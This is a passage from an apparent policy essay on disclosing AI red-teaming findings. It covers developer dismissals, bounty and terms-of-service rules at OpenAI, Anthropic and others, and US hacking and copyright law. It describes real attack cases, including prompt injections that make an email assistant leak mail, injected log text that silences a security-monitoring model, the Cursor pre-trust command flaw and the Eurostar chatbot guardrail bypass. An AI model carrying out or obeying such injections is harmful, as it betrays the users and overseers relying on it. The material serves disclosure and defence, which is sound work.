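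Developers can reasonably dismiss a finding when the output adds nothing to what people can already get. Google's criteria (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online. But a problem can be serious even when the developer is right that the report went to the wrong team. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of incidents in a public database of AI failures, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but the gap is still very large.

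### Intended behaviour

A developer that calls a behaviour intended usually agrees that the attack works. The security company Adversa AI sent Anthropic a report, a video and a safe proof of concept about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a user opened a stranger's project and accepted a prompt to trust the folder, the project could run code on the user's machine. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. In its view, a user who trusts the folder has consented to everything in the project's configuration.

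A more damaging exploit would not settle the disagreement, because Anthropic didn't dispute the damage. The question is what users think they are agreeing to when they accept the prompt. Adversa could ask 20 programmers what they expect the prompt to permit, or look in Anthropic's documentation for a promise of narrower permissions. Anthropic's position is strong if users understand the choice and the feature is valuable to them, but weaker if most click through without knowing that code will run. Adversa found the same behaviour in three other companies' coding agents, which could mean that it is a sensible convention or that all four companies made the same mistake.

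A case at Cursor in the summer of 2026 looks similar, but Cursor changed the behaviour before it dismissed the report. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported that Manifold Security had found a way for a downloaded project to run commands before Cursor's command-line agent asked the user whether to trust it. Manifold sent Cursor a demonstration project and a screen recording on 20 July. On 23 July Cursor released a version that ran the commands only after the user had agreed, and on 29 July it closed the report as informative.

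According to Manifold, Cursor dismissed the finding on the grounds that the victim had to download or open an attacker's project and that the report had not shown a way around the trust check. The second objection is hard to accept, because the commands ran before the check and there was nothing to get around. Manifold replied to the first that downloading projects is what people use the product for. An earlier Cursor flaw also required the victim to download a project, and it received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

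By the time Cursor dismissed the report, Manifold had already demonstrated the problem but still lacked a public notice. Cursor published no advisory and left the new version out of its July list of changes, so people on older versions had no particular reason to update, and another exploit would not have helped them. Manifold published its findings on 10 August and said that the setup commands still ran outside the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent.

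### Prompt injection and duplicate reports

Security researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argues that it is usually only a way to deliver an attack. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after reading the attacker's text.

A stranger's message might get the email assistant to leak a summary of the user's mail by sending an email, loading an image from the stranger's website or visiting a web page. All three attacks start with prompt injection, but each needs a different repair. The developer could require the user's approval for outgoing mail, block images from unknown sites and restrict which pages the assistant may open. These repairs don't depend on training the model to ignore strangers' instructions, which nobody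 can do reliably.

Thacker makes an exception for systems used only to evaluate their input. Suppose a company uses a model to search its security logs for signs of a break-in. An intruder who can write to the logs may add text that stops the model from raising an alarm, and the missed alarm is itself the harm. A person could check every log entry, but that would make the model unnecessary.

However, bug bounty platforms do list prompt injection as a type of flaw, and it was accepted by name in ten of the 14 mentions that Piao and colleagues counted. The category is worth keeping because a developer who blocks outgoing mail still has a model that follows strangers' instructions, and the problem returns as soon as somebody connects the assistant to a calendar or a bank account. Thacker is convincing about which bug the developer can fix this month, but less so when he says that injection is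 almost never the root cause.

His advice on reporting is sound either way. A title such as "unauthorised email sending via AI agent" identifies what the developer needs to repair, whereas "prompt injection" invites the reply that everyone knows about prompt injection. Thacker complains that programme managers have closed reports as duplicates because the reports shared those two words, although the bugs needed different fixes.

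To contest a dismissal as a duplicate, the red-teamer has to show that fixing the earlier flaw would leave the new one open. Outsiders often can't read the earlier report, but they can ask for its date and a one-line description, or wait for the fix and run their test again. If the test still works, a short demonstration should settle the dispute. If the fix stops both attacks, the developer was right. Real duplicates are becoming more common because many people now run the same AI tools on the same code.

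### "We could not reproduce it"

Developers have trusted written claims less since people began using AI to produce reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes an early example that cited a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a crash. He tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Anyone he banned could open a new account. By the time he announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability.

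Larger organisations had the same trouble. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March 2026. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* said most were false or poor. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quoted Google's explanation that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.

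The reports have since improved, at least at curl, where the share of reports confirmed had recovered to about 16% by April. But Stenberg's team needs hours or days to check each one, and can no longer use the quality of the writing to decide which to check first. This is why maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, want something they can run.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects. They used language models to label the reports and had people settle the models' disagreements. When reporters had used AI to reproduce and test a bug, the odds that maintainers would confirm it were 2.25 times as high, after adjusting for the project, the date and the quality of the report. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. Real bugs are easier to reproduce than imaginary ones, so this doesn't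 prove that the extra testing led to more confirmations. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary software bugs, and flaws in a model's behaviour may be harder to confirm.

Working code does not always prove that a finding is valid. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected about 24% of the AI-generated test cases they evaluated, compared with 5% of the others. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes a common fault in which the proof of concept calls an internal function directly, skipping the safeguards that normally surround it, or assumes that the attacker has already broken in by some other means. The developer is right to reject such a report, because the code runs but doesn't show that the product people use is vulnerable. A red-teamer can avoid this problem by testing the released product with its default settings and only the access a real attacker would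 have.

With AI systems, both sides also have to allow for chance. If an attack works one time in ten, a reviewer who tries it three times has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report in good faith. If the attack worked in 14 of the red-teamer's 20 attempts, the probability of three failures in a row is only about 3% (0.3³). It is more likely that the developer has changed the model or is testing with other settings. In both cases, the red-teamer should send the full log before building anything more harmful.

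### Low severity

Many reports describe a real bug that doesn't help an attacker. Stenberg (2026) counted five vulnerabilities among the 45 findings from one AI scanner and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier that year were "just a bug". So a developer who calls a finding minor will often be right, and the red-teamer needs to show what an attacker could do with it.

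A report on the rail operator Eurostar's chatbot lacked that evidence. In 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners found that it could get past the chatbot's guardrails by altering earlier messages in a chat. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the firm also extracted internal information and inserted its own HTML, the code of web pages, into the chatbot's replies. Eurostar maintained that it had never connected the chatbot to customer accounts.

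A developer of red-teaming software objected that most of this was not a vulnerability. Getting past the guardrails of a public help chatbot only gave the user a different conversation. The internal information was the chatbot's standing instructions, which some AI companies publish for their own products. The HTML ran only in the tester's own browser. The server also accepted made-up conversation numbers, which might have let one customer reach another's chat, but nobody had shown that it did. The critic agreed that Eurostar should fix the HTML problem and that the firm's other advice was sound.

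This criticism is mostly fair. The findings were worth reporting, and Eurostar has fixed them, but the evidence didn't support the headline of City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The criticism is harder to judge for the conversation numbers, because Pen Test Partners could not try them on real customers without risking a look at a stranger's chat, which would have been out of scope. A red-teamer in that position can state exactly what is unproven and ask the developer to test it, since the developer can do so without exposing anybody.

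Reputation may also affect borderline decisions. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation score got the better verdict in 155 pairs and the worse one in 66; the scores were equal in the rest. Some of the differing verdicts were probably justified. In one example from the study, a company fixed a flaw that could trick users into clicking on something hidden, while the Kubernetes project rejected the same flaw on its website because a click there could not change anything sensitive. Still, a newcomer with a borderline finding may need stronger proof than a well-known researcher.

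### Silence

Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar in mid-June, through the company's disclosure process, and received no reply. It followed up by email and later on LinkedIn. The low severity of the findings didn't excuse Eurostar's failure to reply, because Eurostar could not have known the severity without reading the report.

A developer who doesn't reply may have rejected the finding, lost it or not reached it yet. Under rain forest puppy's policy, five working days without an answer were enough to justify publishing, but a volunteer project with a long queue can miss that deadline without having dismissed anything. Building an exploit at this stage makes little sense, since nobody has disputed the evidence. The red-teamer would do better to resend the report through another channel, stating the likely harm in the first sentence and giving a date by which they would like an answer.

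Sometimes a developer's measures against bad reports also block a good one. Apple responded to a flood of fake AI bug reports by limiting how many reports a researcher could have open at once and making anyone who reached the limit wait 30 days. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) described how this delayed Bynario, a team of seven that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks. One of them gave an attacker full control of a Mac through its screen-sharing feature. Bynario already had a working exploit, so more proof would not have got it past the limit. Researchers could ask Apple for a higher quota at any time, and Apple contacted Bynario after the team took the story to the *Financial Times*.

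## What terms of service and bounty rules permit

A better demonstration might answer the developer's objection, but an outsider may not have permission to build one. Most AI products run on the developer's servers, so almost every test uses the developer's service under conditions the developer sets.

Those conditions usually appear in three documents. The terms of service are the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. The usage policy lists forbidden uses, and because the terms require customers to follow it, breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Bug bounty rules allow certain tests under stated conditions and often include a safe harbor for researchers who comply.

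The invitation doesn't automatically cancel the bans in the other two documents, though some companies cancel them explicitly. The template *Safe Harbor* clause from disclose.io exempts research from any part of a company's terms or usage policy that would interfere with it, and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* does the same for tests of AI systems. In its bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises only that it won't take legal action over research that follows the rules. It doesn't waive its terms or promise to leave the researcher's account open.

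### One test under conflicting rules

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of model outputs revealing proprietary information about the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from trying to extract protected reasoning by getting around safeguards, so the same test could earn a reward and break the policy. The bounty also covers ways to evade account bans, although OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January, forbid customers from bypassing restrictions on the service.

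OpenAI's specific invitation to test can sensibly be read as overriding its general ban, and suspending someone for a test it had offered to pay for would embarrass the company, but the wording doesn't guarantee that testers are protected. OpenAI lifts its ban on extracting reasoning for uses that a customer's agreement expressly permits, but doesn't state whether the bounty's rules count as such an agreement. It also bans "unsolicited safety testing". A public bounty plausibly solicits tests for the flaws it lists, but not jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes.

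Rules can also conflict when one company builds a product on another's model. Suppose the email assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, and its maker offers a bounty for prompt injections. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies even to people who use Claude through other companies' products. It forbids them to bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. The policy exempts security research within an authorised bounty from its ban on breaking into computer systems, but not from its ban on bypassing guardrails.

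The red-teamer could therefore have the maker's permission and still lack Anthropic's. HackerOne's statement wouldn't provide Anthropic's permission, because it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported when the statement launched in January. The maker is better placed than the red-teamer to ask for that permission, since it already has a contract with Anthropic.

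### Current rules at four developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is built by studying it from outside, except where the law overrides the ban. OpenAI's wording is broader and covers any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services, which might include getting a chatbot to output its standing instructions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid decompiling the service or reducing it to human-readable form. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers had the same bans on reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards in a copy from mid-2025.

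Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid any use that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including harm to its reputation. Read literally, this clause could cover a test whose results would embarrass the company. That reading is hard to reconcile with its bounty rules, in which Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publish.

Bounties often require more proof than a transcript. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time and makes the victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The transcript from the email assistant would meet the first condition but not the second. The decoy test would come much closer to qualifying. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and lets researchers combine several flaws in one report when they need to show impact.

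The two companies differ most on confidentiality. In its policy on assigning CVEs, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to share details of a vulnerability while it works on a fix. Anthropic tells reporters not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or any third party until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. The table gives the date of each text. The date for Anthropic's usage policy comes from ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents.

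| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May customers bypass safeguards? | No (terms, 1 January 2026; usage policies, 20 November 2026) | Only with prior authorisation (usage policy, 12 November 2026) |
| May they reverse engineer the product? | No, unless the law overrides the ban (terms, 1 January 2026) | No, unless the law overrides the ban (consumer terms, 8 October 2025) |
| Does the public bounty cover jailbreaks? | No (safety bounty, 25 March 2026) | No, but Anthropic takes reports by email (bounty rules, 7 May 2026) |
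| Must reporters keep quiet? | OpenAI asks them to while it works on a fix (CVE policy, 20 November 2025) | Yes, until Anthropic confirms in writing (bounty rules, 7 May 2026) |
| When may they publish? | After a fix or mitigation, on a coordinated timeline (CVE policy, 20 November 2025) | At a time they coordinate with Anthropic (bounty rules, 7 May 2026) |

Google's AI bounty of October 2025 also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants people to report them through other channels. The exclusion of prompt injection probably applies only to the technique on its own, since Google accepts some categories of prompt attack.

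The 15 January 2026 terms of X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, prohibit attempts to bypass its controls through jailbreaking or "prompt engineering or injection", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Prompt engineering ordinarily means wording a request carefully, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on what X counts as a bypass.

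### Company policies and suspended accounts in 2024

Researchers were complaining about such terms well before these versions took effect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that the terms of most popular systems prohibited the kind of work that had revealed jailbreaks and other model flaws. The safe harbors that companies did offer mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even if the research embarrassed them.

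Two companies were partial exceptions. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Cohere permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks on its service, according to a summary on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, but made no explicit legal promise.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but described one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. Southen had investigated what he and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on credit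 cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

This evidence shows that companies suspended researchers, but not how often. It came from the authors and their colleagues, who also said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They acknowledged that their sample left out people the terms had deterred from such research entirely. They also said researchers had an incentive to study milder attacks to avoid trouble. That could lead to more dismissals, since a mild demonstration is easier to call harmless.

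In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic's consumer terms now direct customers to instructions for appealing a suspension. But in its 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic still reserves sole discretion to decide whether researchers acted in good faith, though it says it will generally presume they did if they follow the rules.

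### Paid jailbreaks and access for vetted researchers

Developers have also begun to authorise some of the tests that their terms forbid. Anthropic ran an invite-only bounty for flaws in model safety, then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics, against a safety system it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announces a higher top reward of $25,000 for jailbreaks of a filter meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

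OpenAI offered the same sum in April 2026 for a single prompt that would make its model answer five questions about biological safety. Under the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the company vets applicants, and a nondisclosure agreement covers every prompt, output, finding and message. The public Safety Bug Bounty is open to far more people but pays less, with a maximum of $7,500 according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

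These programmes give red-teamers clear permission, but only for the questions and dates the developer chooses. They don't cover someone who finds a jailbreak in an ordinary product between campaigns, or on a subject the developer didn't choose.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which people can apply to use its products with adjusted safeguards. A security researcher whose legitimate requests keep triggering a filter can get it adjusted this way. Verification is much less useful to a red-teamer who wants to know whether an ordinary customer can defeat the filter, because that test has to run against the safeguards the customer has. Anthropic also doesn't describe verification as authorisation to jailbreak Claude.

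Such access can come with its own confidentiality rules. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partner organisations its Mythos model for cybersecurity work and at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

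### Whether protection survives a dismissal

Anthropic's rules leave unclear whether the safe harbor still covers a red-teamer who builds an exploit after their report has been closed as out of scope. The generous reading is that "out of scope" affects only the bounty payment, and a researcher who follows the guidelines remains protected. The strict reading is that the safe harbor covers only research in accordance with the policy, so a test for something outside the policy doesn't qualify.

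The generous reading is better for ordinary security flaws, because Anthropic's list describes them as "excluded from rewards". The strict reading is better for jailbreaks, because Anthropic places them outside the programme altogether and its usage policy requires prior authorisation. Anthropic does invite people who "encounter" a jailbreak to email the details, but that doesn't clearly permit them to look for one. The earlier *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which Anthropic last updated on 14 February 2025, excluded red-teaming of its models from the policy itself.

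Even a protected researcher must not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. If Anthropic dismisses a finding as theoretical, the researcher can arguably gather stronger evidence within that limit. There is less room to do so if Anthropic agrees that the behaviour occurs but dismisses it as out of scope. Anthropic would decide whether an attempt to demonstrate impact justified the extra exploitation.

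It is as unclear here as under CERT/CC's template whether the decoy test is allowed, because Anthropic's ban on taking data out has no exception for decoys either. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* advises researchers to clarify borderline conduct with the programme before they begin. The red-teamer should describe the proposed test, name the accounts and ask for written approval, and shouldn't treat a lack of reply as permission.

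OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) contains no safe harbor and refers researchers to the bounty's rules. According to SecurityWeek, those rules also govern the safety bounty, with some additions. OpenAI may reward reports of flaws outside its listed categories if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The possibility of a discretionary reward doesn't give researchers permission to test near the edge of the scope, although a generous reader could take it as an invitation. Once OpenAI has replied that it doesn't want a certain kind of report, further testing is hard to call solicited.

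### Whether the duty of silence survives

Anthropic's confidentiality clause has no deadline and no exception for closed reports. Read strictly, it would bind a red-teamer until Anthropic released them in writing, which might never happen. Anthropic would then have the control over publication that vendors had before CERT/CC set its 45-day deadline. The clause would also prevent the red-teamer from going to a coordinator, although Anthropic does let researchers report similar flaws to other companies.

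The looser reading fits the clause's wording less well than the strict one, but it fits the stated purpose better. Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. If it has decided that the behaviour is intended and needs no change, there is no fix to wait for. This argument is weaker for a jailbreak that Anthropic closed as out of scope, since the company may still think the details dangerous. Anthropic also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which a red-teamer should check before relying on either reading.

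A red-teamer can't easily argue that the programme still protects their research but that its confidentiality clause no longer binds them. The clause and the promise not to sue probably both apply if the finding falls within the programme, and may both stop applying if it doesn't. It would be fair for the promise to keep covering tests run before the developer dismissed the finding, but Anthropic's rules don't guarantee that.

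OpenAI's request in its CVE policy is easier to satisfy. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix, and a company that has rejected a report isn't working on one. However, the policy only describes publication after a fix or mitigation. The bounty has had stricter terms. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had to keep details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, and SiliconANGLE (2023) added that the company aimed to do so within 90 days. Anyone who reported through the bounty needs to check its current rules as well as the CVE policy. The nondisclosure agreement for the biological bounty is the most restrictive, because it covers all findings, including any that OpenAI dismisses.

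Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, criticised the 2023 rule, telling TechTarget that flaws OpenAI chose not to fix could still be a significant risk and that the public should know about them. OpenAI takes a similar view of flaws it finds in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says it may publish if the vendor hasn't acted diligently, or if the two disagree materially about severity or patching. The policy is a good argument for outside red-teamers to use when asking OpenAI for permission to publish, but it gives them no contractual right to do so.

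In any case, before publishing, the red-teamer should send the developer a draft and a proposed date, and ask for written confirmation that it has no objection. A developer that really believes the finding is harmless has little reason to refuse. If it does refuse, the red-teamer at least learns that the developer sees some risk in publication, and can ask what it plans to do about that risk.

### Telling researchers from attackers

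Developers have a serious reason for strict terms. A red-teamer trying to get forbidden instructions out of a model may type exactly what an attacker would, and if developers exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts, but they think companies could manage it by reviewing projects in advance or suspensions afterwards.

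The developers' argument is strongest for automatic blocking, which has to work before anyone can investigate, and for answers that would be dangerous no matter who received them. It is weaker when a test runs between two accounts the researcher has already declared. Developers can also use information from outside the prompt. Anthropic, for example, requires bounty researchers to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to each request. An attacker could join the programme for cover, but their requests would then carry their HackerOne name.

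Anthropic could extend this labelling to research on jailbreaks, though staff would need time to review it. Strict terms may leave attackers knowing more about a model's flaws than honest researchers do, because only honest researchers obey them. The difficulty of judging prompts doesn't justify requiring a researcher to stay silent after a dismissal, because by then the developer has a full report, can question the researcher, and has decided not to act.

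## What the law protects, and what safe harbor proposals would add

A red-teamer who breaks a developer's terms can lose their account but has not necessarily broken the law. In the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, the legality depends mainly on two federal laws, both passed long before anyone could attack a computer with instructions in plain English. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) covers hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

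### What counts as hacking in the United States

The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It also punishes people who intentionally damage a system by sending it a program or command, for example one that deletes data or takes a service down. The system's owner can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum.

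For years, courts disagreed about whether someone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex, but the sites' terms prohibited false information. John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, held that breaking such terms would not be a crime under the CFAA. The case closely resembles AI red-teaming, because the researchers wanted to test an automated system for unfair behaviour without its owner's consent. But it was a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

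The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his access, because a person does that only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as other files, folders or databases. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, regardless of the person's motive.

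However, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether limits in a contract or policy also count. A developer could therefore still argue that a clause in its terms barred access to part of its system, although *Van Buren* makes that argument harder when the clause only restricts how customers use a service they are allowed to access.

The decoy test on the email assistant looks fairly safe under this reading. The red-teamer owns both mailboxes, made up the figures and is entitled to send messages between the two accounts. Reading a stranger's mail would be different, because no customer is authorised to open another customer's mailbox. An exploit that reached the developer's internal servers would also pass a gate, even if it started from the red-teamer's own account. An exploit that made the assistant delete shared data could fall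 under the separate offence of causing damage.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The user may just talk to the model and get an answer that the developer trained it to withhold, so it is debatable whether the user has entered anything. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use the CFAA to sue researchers for accessing a model in an unintended way, but they also say the legal analysis of adversarial attacks on AI is complicated. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued in its defence in February 2024 that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper over that research, but the argument might still alarm a researcher with less money.

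When a developer dismisses a report, the red-teamer keeps the permission they had as a customer and gains no more, but a cease-and-desist letter can withdraw that permission. Facebook sent one to Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures continued. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company had been accessing Facebook's computers without authorisation since it received the letter. The court also said that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under the CFAA, a red-teamer whose report has been closed as "informative" can probably keep testing their own account, but one who has received such a letter should stop and find a lawyer.

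The CFAA concerns access and damage, so it doesn't ordinarily apply to someone who publicly describes a flaw. Prosecutors could still treat someone as an accomplice if they published an exploit to help others break in.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

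The policy has no exception for findings that the developer has rejected. A red-teamer who builds a decoy exploit because the developer called a flaw theoretical is still investigating that flaw, and testing only their own accounts is good evidence that they tried to avoid harm. If they publish, they must meet the policy's condition that the information be used to promote security. An advisory that tells customers which feature to switch off clearly meets it, but a ready-to-run attack on a product with no fix might not. A prosecutor would still need to consider why the researcher published the attack. Threatening to publish unless the developer pays would forfeit the protection, since the department gives extortion as its example of bad faith.

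The Justice Department's policy has serious limits. It binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. It gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court, and any attorney general could change it. It covers research on security flaws, so a study of whether a model marks down job applicants for their surnames may fall outside it. In an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra list discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate imagery among the subjects that existing protections may not cover. When they wrote, soon after the Copyright Office's October 2024 decision, the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

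States have their own computer crime laws and prosecutors. In October 2021, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri state website was sending teachers' Social Security numbers to visitors in the code of its pages. The newspaper warned the state and held its story until officials had removed the pages. The governor, Mike Parson, still called the reporter a hacker and asked for a prosecution. Four months later, the local prosecutor declined to bring charges. The reporter had built no exploit and had waited for the fix. Such care improves a researcher's chances in court but can't rule out an investigation.

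### Contract claims that remain

A company that can't show hacking may still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ probably had not violated the CFAA, because anyone could view the pages. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping.

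hiQ was a business that copied data on a large scale, and a developer would find it harder to prove that two test mailboxes had cost it anything. Damages in contract law are meant to compensate for a loss. Even so, a lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a court can order someone to keep a promise of confidentiality. The greatest contractual risk may therefore be in publishing, especially for a red-teamer who accepted a nondisclosure agreement to get into a programme. For someone who never promised secrecy, the developer would have to rely on the clauses about testing.

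A written dismissal may help the red-teamer in such a case, because a developer that has called the flaw harmless will struggle to argue that the test caused serious damage. The developer's reply is therefore worth keeping.

### The copyright ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA generally forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs count as copyrighted works, so decrypting an app to examine its code can break the law even if the researcher never copies it for anyone else. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and reconsiders them every three years.

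One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, which it defines much as the Justice Department does. It applies to a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or to a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work. A red-teamer can therefore rely on it to examine a coding agent installed on their own laptop, but it offers much less to someone testing a chatbot on the developer's servers, because the developer would first have to authorise the testing.

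In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI systems. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on security research law, supported protecting wider "trustworthiness" research and supplied safe harbor language. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for specific protection. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the office denied the petition in October 2024.

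Its reason was more favourable to red-teamers than the result. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office did not regard three common techniques as circumvention under section 1201:

- getting past a model's guardrails with prompt injections or jailbreak prompts
- opening a new account after a suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given period

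If the law doesn't forbid these acts, researchers don't need an exemption. The petitioners also had to show that section 1201 was causing their difficulties, and the office concluded that an exemption would not solve them. An exemption from copyright law can't restore a suspended account. Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, said afterwards that the office had not passed judgement on the research, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

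This reasoning gives a red-teamer a good answer to a threatening letter that cites section 1201, but it is an agency's interpretation, which a court could reject. It also applies only to copyright law. Opening a new account after a ban may not circumvent a digital lock, but after the Power Ventures decision it could look like unauthorised access under the CFAA if the developer had clearly told the person to stay away. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that breaking encryption for AI research whose purpose isn't security is probably still illegal.

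When a red-teamer builds an exploit after a dismissal, the technique matters more than the developer's reply. If the exploit depends on decrypting the assistant's app, it involves a digital lock, and the red-teamer would need the security research exemption, which doesn't depend on whether the developer accepted the report. A decoy attack carried out through ordinary email involves no such lock.

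Section 1201 can also restrict what researchers publish, because it bans distributing tools designed primarily for circumvention. The exemptions granted every three years don't apply to that ban. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break a lock on their own device but not to give others the program that does it.

Two disputes show how the DMCA has affected papers and code. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to break its methods of marking songs to prevent copying. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues succeeded, and gave up the prize rather than keep their results confidential. The industry sent them a letter mentioning the DMCA in April 2001, and they withdrew their paper from a workshop. They sued for the right to publish, the industry said it had never meant to sue them, and they presented the paper that August. In the other dispute, Eric Corley,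 who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had put a program for decrypting DVDs on the magazine's website. An appeals court agreed in November 2001 that code was a form of speech, but upheld an order against distributing the program because of what it did when people ran it.

When an exploit breaks a digital lock, these cases give a red-teamer a legal reason to publish an explanation without a finished tool. That reason doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts if, as the Copyright Office believes, they don't circumvent any such lock.

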